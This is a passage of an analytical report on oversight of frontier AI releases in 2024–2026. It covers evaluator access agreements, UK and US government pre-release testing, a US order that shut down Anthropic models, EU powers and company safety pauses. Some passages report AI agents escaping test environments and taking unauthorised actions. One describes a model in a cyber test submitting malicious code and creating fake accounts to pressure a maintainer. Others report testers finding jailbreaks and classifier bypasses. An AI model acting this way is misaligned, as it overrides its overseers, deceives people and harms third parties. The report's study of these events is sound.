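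An evaluator that can't disclose its limits may therefore do harm, since its name reassures people more than its work justifies. Apollo's right to describe those limits guards against this. It also gives Apollo some bargaining power, because OpenAI must either widen the access or let Apollo say publicly how narrow it was. Chen's irritation suggests the criticism stung. Talks were still under way in early December, so it's too early to know whether the criticism worked or whether OpenAI will invite Apollo back.

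### Which terms could affect a release?

An evaluator could read every training record at OpenAI and have no effect on a launch if nobody with power over the launch heard its conclusions in time.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with the committee directly. This is probably the most promising term in any of these agreements, though it has received little attention. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the committee can halt a release, but it relies heavily on management for its information, so a report that management can't edit would help. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the committee may be the only body outside management that learns what Transluce found about them.

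METR's access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could matter because METR may find a problem early, when it is easier to fix. But OpenAI could continue the run despite the finding, since METR has no known right to stop it.

The right to publish influences companies more slowly. A critical report about a released model can embarrass the company, attract regulators and make the company more careful next time, but it can't do much about the model it describes. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is therefore a serious restriction, because public pressure could change a release decision most easily before the model comes out. OpenAI understandably doesn't want outsiders to reveal its unreleased products. It could prevent that and still let evaluators say, without giving details, that they have an unresolved safety concern about a coming release.

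Payment and length of stay mainly affect the quality of the findings. An unpaid evaluator is more believable, and four months allow more thorough work than six weeks. A company can also easily schedule a release before or after a short visit, which GovAI's proposal for continuous assessment would prevent. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

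It would help most if OpenAI promised not to release a model until the evaluator had reported on it to the committee. Even a fairly narrow assessment would then arrive in time for the release decision. Transluce's published terms contain no such promise, and its six weeks run until about mid-January, regardless of what OpenAI plans to release before then.

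## How has governments' access to models before release changed?

Governments first tested unreleased AI models because companies agreed to let them. By the end of 2026, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the European Commission had gained the legal power to restrict a model's sale. The institutes that test models before release still have neither power. They work with what developers send them, and since September the White House has tried to control what American developers send to Britain.

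### Britain's promise of early access

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, leading companies and a group of governments agreed that states should help test the most capable new models before and after release. Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute to do this for Britain. The summit agreement wasn't binding, and it didn't specify how long testers would need access to a model or what a company should do about a bad result.

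These gaps soon caused friction. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April Politico reported that Anthropic had released its latest models without giving the institute early access, and that OpenAI and Meta hadn't shared their next ones. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

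Clark had a point. The institute was less than six months old, and it wanted access to valuable, unfinished models in the weeks when their developers were busiest. Anthropic did submit the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. But a company could keep the promise for one model and break it for the next, and the government could do little except complain.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. This probably had little effect on its access to unreleased models, because its tests of them already focused on weapons and hacking.

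### The first joint tests

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Working with its British counterpart, the institute could also advise the companies on safety improvements, but it announced no power to delay a release.

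That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and for the strength of its safeguards. The model solved 13 of the US institute's 40 hacking challenges, one fewer than OpenAI's o1-preview. It succeeded 36 per cent of the time on the British institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, against 29 per cent for the best earlier model. Publicly known jailbreaks got past its built-in refusals in most cases. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later.

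The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, covered the same subjects except safeguards. The model solved 18 of the 40 hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved. In biology and software development it did roughly as well as the comparison models. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, 13 days before the institutes published their results.

Neither company is known to have changed its model, its safeguards or its release date because of these tests. They had no strong reason to, because the institutes gave no verdict on whether the models were fit for release, and the scores were close to those of models already on sale. Anthropic also judged that its model lacked the dangerous abilities that would have required stronger safeguards under its own policy, so it could tolerate jailbreaks that would have been alarming a year later.

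### Tests that changed the safeguards

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place, and the testing arguably became more useful.

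Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its screening classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found a range of weaknesses. Testing of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, had similar results.

| Model | Tester | Main finding | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | Both institutes | Known jailbreaks usually worked | None |
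| o1 (December 2024) | Both institutes | Better at hacking than the comparison models in the US tests | None |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (May and August 2025) | Both institutes | Several ways round the classifiers | Anthropic strengthened the classifiers and redesigned part of the system |
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | CAISI | Two flaws that, combined with another attack, let an intruder take control about half the time | OpenAI fixed them within a business day, after release |
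| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (July and August 2025) | UK institute | More than a dozen weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse | OpenAI made technical fixes and retrained classifiers |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | UK institute | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round | OpenAI worked on the reported ones before launch |

Developers' known responses all followed tests of safeguards or security, so the institutes' clearest successes came where their advice was easiest to follow. A working jailbreak is hard to dispute, and the developer can often fix it without delaying the launch. A high score for hacking ability is harder to act on, because the company can't easily remove the ability and may have to choose between delaying the model and accepting the risk.

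CAISI gained more partners in 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form.

### The June 2026 order

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he cancelled a Biden-era order that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. Loesel (2026) recalls in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Trump called it one of his predecessor's most "radical practices". But in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and on 2 June Trump signed an order on testing such models.

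Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get it early.

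In the text, the period of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although many accounts describe it as 30 days before release. Those partners may have the model for some time before the public does, so the government could see it considerably more than 30 days before it goes on general sale. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also comply.

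The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. The order gives the main jobs to the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, and CAISI's parent agency is only a consultant. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and that CAISI might no longer be able to publish its findings.

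The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Read narrowly, this rules out only such a requirement based on that section. Another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

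Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK institute and private testers attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

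Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised concerns about jailbreaks. Anthropic said the technique it had seen amounted to asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

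Politico reported that Dario Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). If so, the government used its legal power only after persuasion failed.

The government lifted its restrictions in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. In a letter to Anthropic quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had produced "significant progress". On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable was available again the next day.

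Anthropic had added a classifier that it said blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described CAISI's view of the old safeguards correctly, the government's own specialists didn't share the alarm that led to the shutdown. Officials may have had classified evidence that Anthropic hadn't seen, but they have never published a technical case for the shutdown.

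The legal basis was also uncertain. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the rules a "strained fit" for access to a chatbot, because a user has only potential access to answers the model hasn't written yet. The department could in principle have put the model itself on its control list, but the administration had scrapped the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

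### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, with Fable still offline, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone the next day.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on this release since before Anthropic shut off its models. OpenAI may therefore have been cooperative from the start, but seeing what happened to Anthropic could still have made refusing much harder after 12 June.

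In July CNBC reported that the government would also have to approve the lists of partners who get early access. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

The administration finished the framework required by the June order around the end of July but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people whom officials had briefed. The framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and doesn't clearly define which of them are advanced or dangerous enough to count. During the 30-day review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. If those limits cover a company's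 own researchers, the review would also restrict internal deployment, something no government tester had done before.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. The government would then avoid testing the unfinished checkpoints that outside testers often got, but it would also find problems later in development.

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) described a 30 October letter in which the government withheld all 30 records it had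 found, totaling 60 pages. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because if it were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who reviews a model, how long reviewers have and how a company can object.

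### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now effectively licenses models. Conner accepts that no single step created a licence, but says the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can use a model, and that companies comply because they know about the export controls. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a later article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists what the secrecy leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

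The argument also has support on the right. Before the framework existed, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as an involuntary pre-approval system and treated the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The official texts only partly support Conner. The order doesn't require developers to submit models or penalize them for refusing, and Lutnick's letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for the two Anthropic models. A company that ignored the framework would break no published rule, but it would risk another export-control directive, with no published standard to cite in its defence and no clear way to appeal. "De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of the pressure on the leading American developers, though not on developers of open models, which the framework exempts.

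A proper licensing system would protect companies better, because applicants normally know the criteria and the deadline and can challenge a refusal in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly called the June shutdown the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

### Britain loses its place in the queue

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra at about the same time.

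The likely reason emerged three weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

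The American concern has some basis, since each extra copy of a model that can break into computers must also be guarded. The institute had also just had a serious accident. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how, during the institute's cyber tests in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed, and the institute has since tightened its testing environment. There is no sign that the accident led to the American request.

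Still, the institute has found weaknesses in nearly every safeguard it is known to have attacked, including those of GPT-5.6. If it sees models only after the US review, it may have too little time to find such weaknesses before launch. The institute had spent three years earning the companies' trust, but it lost access to Mythos 5.1, apparently because of a decision by a government it had no contract with.

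### What the European Commission can do

The European Union relies on legislation. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, who may get access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access for an evaluation can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

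The European Commission doesn't approve models before release. Developers must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, which usually depends on the computing power used in training. That can give the Commission early warning. But developers that follow the EU's code of practice need only send their full risk report by the time the model goes on sale, so the Commission will often start its assessment when Europeans are already using the model.

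There is no public record of the Commission restricting a model so far. By October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly before the end of the month. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers, which are strong over a finished product, are weak during testing, when these incidents happened.

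### Goodwill or compulsion?

| Arrangement | Why the developer gives access | What the government can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | It has agreed to, and the US government doesn't object | Tell the developer |
| CAISI | It has agreed to | Tell the developer and other agencies |
| June 2026 order | It chooses to, knowing that export controls exist | Ask for a limited or later release |
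| US export controls | They give the government no access to test a model | Bar foreign users, which closed Fable 5 to everyone |
| European Commission | It risks a fine if it refuses | Require safeguards, restrict sales or order a withdrawal |

Voluntary access has produced most of the useful testing so far. Anthropic gave testers early versions of its classifiers, and OpenAI fixed flaws within a day. A company that saw the testers as enforcers might have shared less and argued more. Loesel also warns that politicians can misuse any government power to block a product. The administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models makes that a realistic worry.

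Voluntary testing is least reliable when a test would be most inconvenient, because a developer in a hurry can skip the test or ignore the result. Mandatory testing would also cover reluctant developers, and it would protect a careful company from losing customers to a rival that refuses to take part. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order has already created part of what a mandatory system would need, a government benchmark that can detect when a model has become dangerous.

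Whether voluntary or compulsory testing works better depends partly on how many models companies would submit voluntarily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a willing company gives testers enough access to find 60 per cent of a model's serious problems, and then fixes 80 per cent of those. Voluntary testing removes 48 per cent of the problems (0.6 × 0.8). Under compulsion, the company might share only what it must, so that testers find 50 per cent, but it has to fix them all. Compulsory testing then removes 50 per cent, which is almost the same. But if the company submits only two models out of three when testing is voluntary, voluntary testing removes just 32 per cent of the problems across all its models, and compulsion is clearly better.

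The case against compulsion is strongest when officials can use it at their own discretion. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* objects that the June order continues a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rules. A mistaken order also does more damage than mistaken advice. For example, Anthropic's customers lost Fable for 19 days over a technique that may have been harmless.

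Few of these critics want the government to stay out altogether. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for public standards that accepts security review before release as reasonable. On the day it lost both models, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The European system comes closest to such a process, although it acts late. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

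Such a law would also have to settle who does the testing and whom the testers answer to. CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. A company that disagreed with a test result would have reason to suspect a political motive, even if the testers did their work properly.

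## Has a safety body ever stopped or delayed a release?

There is no public record of a safety body stopping or delaying a frontier model against the wishes of the company's management. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have postponed or restricted releases on safety grounds at least four times, and paused or delayed training at least four times. Each time, a chief executive or the company as a whole announced the decision. Safety bodies may still have influenced these decisions, because a chief executive who accepts advice to wait will usually present the decision as the company's own.

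### The known holds

The table includes pauses in training as well as holds on releases, because pauses can delay later releases. It leaves out the limits that the US government demanded or requested in June 2026.

| What the company held back | When and how long | Stated reason | Who announced it | Evidence of a safety body's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss | July to August 2025, a few weeks | More safety tests before an irreversible release | Sam Altman | Outside reviewers changed the test method, but nobody has said they caused the delay |
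| Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | April to June 2026, about two months | Its hacking ability | Dario Amodei | None |
| Astra | 7 August to 3 September 2026, 27 days | It might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks | OpenAI and Altman | The safety framework required a slowdown, but OpenAI named no body |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Summer 2026, two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and the warning about Astra | OpenAI | None |
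| Some of Anthropic's training and hacking tests | Summer 2026, up to several weeks, with some training still on hold on 1 September | Three incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions | Anthropic | None |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks | Security of the model's weights, and alignment | Amodei | None |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Announced 30 November 2026, open-ended | Safeguards against misuse need to improve | Amodei | None |
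| Development of OpenAI's next flagship model | Announced 30 November 2026, length unclear | Safety, with few details | Altman and Greg Brockman | None |

OpenAI's delay to its open-weight model was the second in four weeks, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Altman said OpenAI needed more time to review high-risk areas, but outsiders can't check whether safety was the only reason. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had introduced a rival open model, Kimi K2, that same week, and a company that wanted time to improve its product would probably prefer to give safety as the reason.

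Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was a milder hold. Amodei announced on social media that the model would not go on general release and that "defenders" would get early access (gentic.news, *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders*). Selected organisations used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Everyone else had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. The restriction let Anthropic learn from real use without giving attackers the same tool.

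OpenAI was slowing development of Astra because its written Preparedness Framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government doesn't seem to have forced the decision. Axios thought OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing progress on its own model because of cyber risks. Anthropic had restricted customers' access to Mythos Preview four months earlier, but OpenAI also stopped some of its own work on Astra.

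This makes Astra the best public evidence that a safety framework can delay a release. It is weaker evidence that a safety body can, because the company's leaders could have read the test results and applied the rule themselves.

The table leaves out one possible hold. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The higher estimate might explain the decision, but companies also keep models private because they are too expensive to run or because a better one is nearly ready.

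Google DeepMind has no publicly documented hold of this kind. Its internal safety councils may have delayed models without anyone outside hearing about it.

### Whose decision was it?

When OpenAI announced the slowdown of Astra, Altman explained it to the public. "We need a little longer to do this safely," he wrote, adding that he hoped it would not be too long (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026)). Amodei also used "we" when he announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, saying that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026)). He doesn't mention the responsible scaling officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust in the quoted paragraph.

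In the coverage, safety staff mostly comment on decisions already made. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". Mia Glaese, described as OpenAI's safety lead in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), said things were "very far from everything running back to normal". Neither comment shows who first proposed slowing down, or whether anyone objected.

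The pressure may also have come from ordinary employees. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of 28 July. OpenAI announced the slowdown of Astra ten days later, which fits that account. But the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who became the company's responsible scaling officer in 2024. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Since so many leaders supported the letter from the start, it is hard to tell whether employees persuaded them. July's security incidents could also have led to the same pauses without the letter.

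Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to tell O'Brien in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release. If he would have declined either way, we can't infer anything about the committee's influence from his refusal. Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be a big deal or "just the words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

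### What does a record without vetoes tell us?

A veto here means a safety body blocking a release that management wants. Outsiders may see many releases and no vetoes because the body is powerless, because the models were safe, because the company fixed problems before anyone had to vote, or because a veto happened in secret.

A body might also have a written veto but not dare to use it, because it expects management to ignore the decision or replace its members. Such a body is powerless in practice.

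Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has released 15 models without a known veto. This record is certain if its safety body is powerless, but has a probability of only 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, if the body is strong and blocks 10 per cent of releases. The record is about five times as likely with a powerless body (1 ÷ 0.21), so someone who began with even odds between the two should put the chance that the body is powerless at about 83 per cent.

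The result changes a great deal if strong bodies rarely need to block anything, or if outsiders don't hear about it when they do:

| What a strong body would do | Chance of 15 releases with no known veto | Odds in favour of a powerless body | Chance that the body is powerless, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 10 per cent of releases in public | 0.21 | 4.9 to 1 | 83% |
| Block 10 per cent, with outsiders hearing of three vetoes in ten | 0.63 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
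| Settle most problems early and block 1 per cent | 0.86 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| Block nothing, because every model was safe | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

At a veto rate of 1 per cent, about 157 releases without a veto would provide as much evidence as 15 would at a rate of 10 per cent. Even at eight releases a year, reaching 157 would take almost 20 years.

There is some evidence that companies address problems early. Government testers' findings led Anthropic to strengthen its classifiers and OpenAI to work on GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch, without anyone having to block a release.

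Secrecy is also a realistic explanation, because companies have sometimes delayed disclosing their pauses. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI described its two-week training pause in the past tense. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it came out that Anthropic had paused some training too, after the July incidents. Anthropic may have meant only that it saw no need for a broad slowdown, but a list of pauses compiled in mid-August would have omitted at least one.

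The known holds don't show how much influence a safety body has. When a chief executive announces a hold, the body may have persuaded them, as an influential body often would, or they may have decided without it, and the announcement would look the same. How often management rejects the body's advice would be more informative. A company could publish each year, without naming models, how many delays the body recommended and how many management accepted. If the body recommended five delays, accepting all of them would be good evidence of its influence, and accepting none would be good evidence against it. If it recommended none, we would still have to find out whether it had looked hard enough.

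### What did the holds cost?

The companies don't seem to have lost many customers because of the short holds. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that about a week after Astra's release, so many people were using it that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI may have lost some sales in August, but launching a few weeks late probably didn't hurt it much, since it didn't have enough computing power for its customers in September.

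During its summer pauses, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). AInauten's summary of the report adds that outside cyber tests of unreleased models stopped. As a side effect, the pause reduced one kind of outside checking while Anthropic was trying to make its own tests safer.

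The reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before they could return to their old jobs. This is a sensible way to end a hold because the teams have to finish the work first, whereas a fixed end date would let them simply wait.

The November 2026 delay looks like a bigger sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half the lead of a company that was three months ahead.

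Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that shareholders won't necessarily punish a company for a short, well-explained delay. This is weak evidence, though, because it covers only one morning's trading and the price may have risen for other reasons.

### What did they achieve?

Some of the holds changed what the public received. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking tools to selected testers, as Fried (2026) reported two days before the launch in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. The public version of Mythos had safeguards that the preview didn't need because only chosen organisations could use it. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The US government still forced Anthropic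 to withdraw it three days later over a possible jailbreak.

It is too early to judge the November delay by its results, but Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports the group's estimates of its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can keep improving its methods.

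Lifland thought another of Anthropic's measures would do more if it lasted. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic kept to this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the forecasting model predicts a median delay of about two weeks in AI becoming able to do all AI research, and about four weeks in it becoming able to do nearly all office work. Anthropic currently calls the waiting period an experiment.

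Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same group's model, so their figure is not an independent check on Lifland's. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher, writing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that the 14-day promise was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the critical point. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days to that period, even if all other research stopped during them.

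These estimates are a fair test of whether Anthropic is slowing the arrival of dangerous AI, but Amodei gave a narrower reason for delaying pretraining. He said the company needed time mainly to better secure the next model's weights and improve its alignment. If six weeks of work prevented the theft of that model, the delay would have been worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous AI by only two days. The estimates don't measure this benefit, and outsiders can't easily measure it either.

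They also can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. That is plausible, because Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public pretence. The staff transfers also count against this explanation, since they disrupt the teams that build the models.

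OpenAI's similar delay is even harder to assess. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Altman and Brockman disclosed it a few hours after Amodei's essay came out. It isn't clear how long OpenAI's delay will last. Anthropic has given a minimum length for its own, and Nolan reported that the company may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic hasn't said whether the responsible scaling officer will have to agree before training starts.

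## What prevents a company from taking authority back?

A company can take back most of the authority it has given its safety bodies by rewriting its own policy. California law requires the company to publish the new version and follow it, but doesn't require a safety body that can stop a release. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require one either. The authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is probably the hardest to withdraw, because OpenAI agreed to it with two attorneys general.

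### Who can remove which power

| Who can remove it | Example | What makes removal difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The Safety Advisory Group's role in OpenAI's release decisions | The board can reverse the decision |
| Board | The responsible scaling officer's approval of Anthropic's releases | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
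| Outside trust | The independence of Anthropic's outside reviewers | The trust has to approve the company's choice |
| Contract partner | Apollo's right to describe the limits of its access at OpenAI | OpenAI can't change the terms alone, but it can let the pilot end |
| Regulator | The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release | OpenAI would have to persuade California's attorney general or risk a lawsuit |
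| Legislature | The duty to follow a published safety framework | Lawmakers would have to change the law |

The trust's position is weaker than the table suggests. Its right to approve reviewers comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can change after only consulting the trust. The trustees' say over who sits on the board protects them better because it doesn't depend on the policy. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

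The responsible scaling officer may be slightly better protected. If the policy does require the chief executive and the officer to propose every change together, the officer could block a change to the role by refusing to propose it. But the chief executive might then replace the officer with someone more willing to agree.

### How companies change their frameworks

| Framework | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | What the company must publish |
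|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | The chief executive and the officer | The board, after consulting the trust | The new version and a list of changes, by the date it takes effect |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Not specified; the advisory group reviews proposals | Leadership | An announcement if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because of a rival |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Not specified | Not specified; the Safety and Security Committee oversees material changes | Material changes and the reasons for them, within 30 days |
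| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Anthropic has the clearest rule and has used it often, putting nine versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in under five months. It has published marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller updates but lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most. That is understandable for a complete rewrite, and the company explained its reasons, but readers had to work out which protections it had removed.

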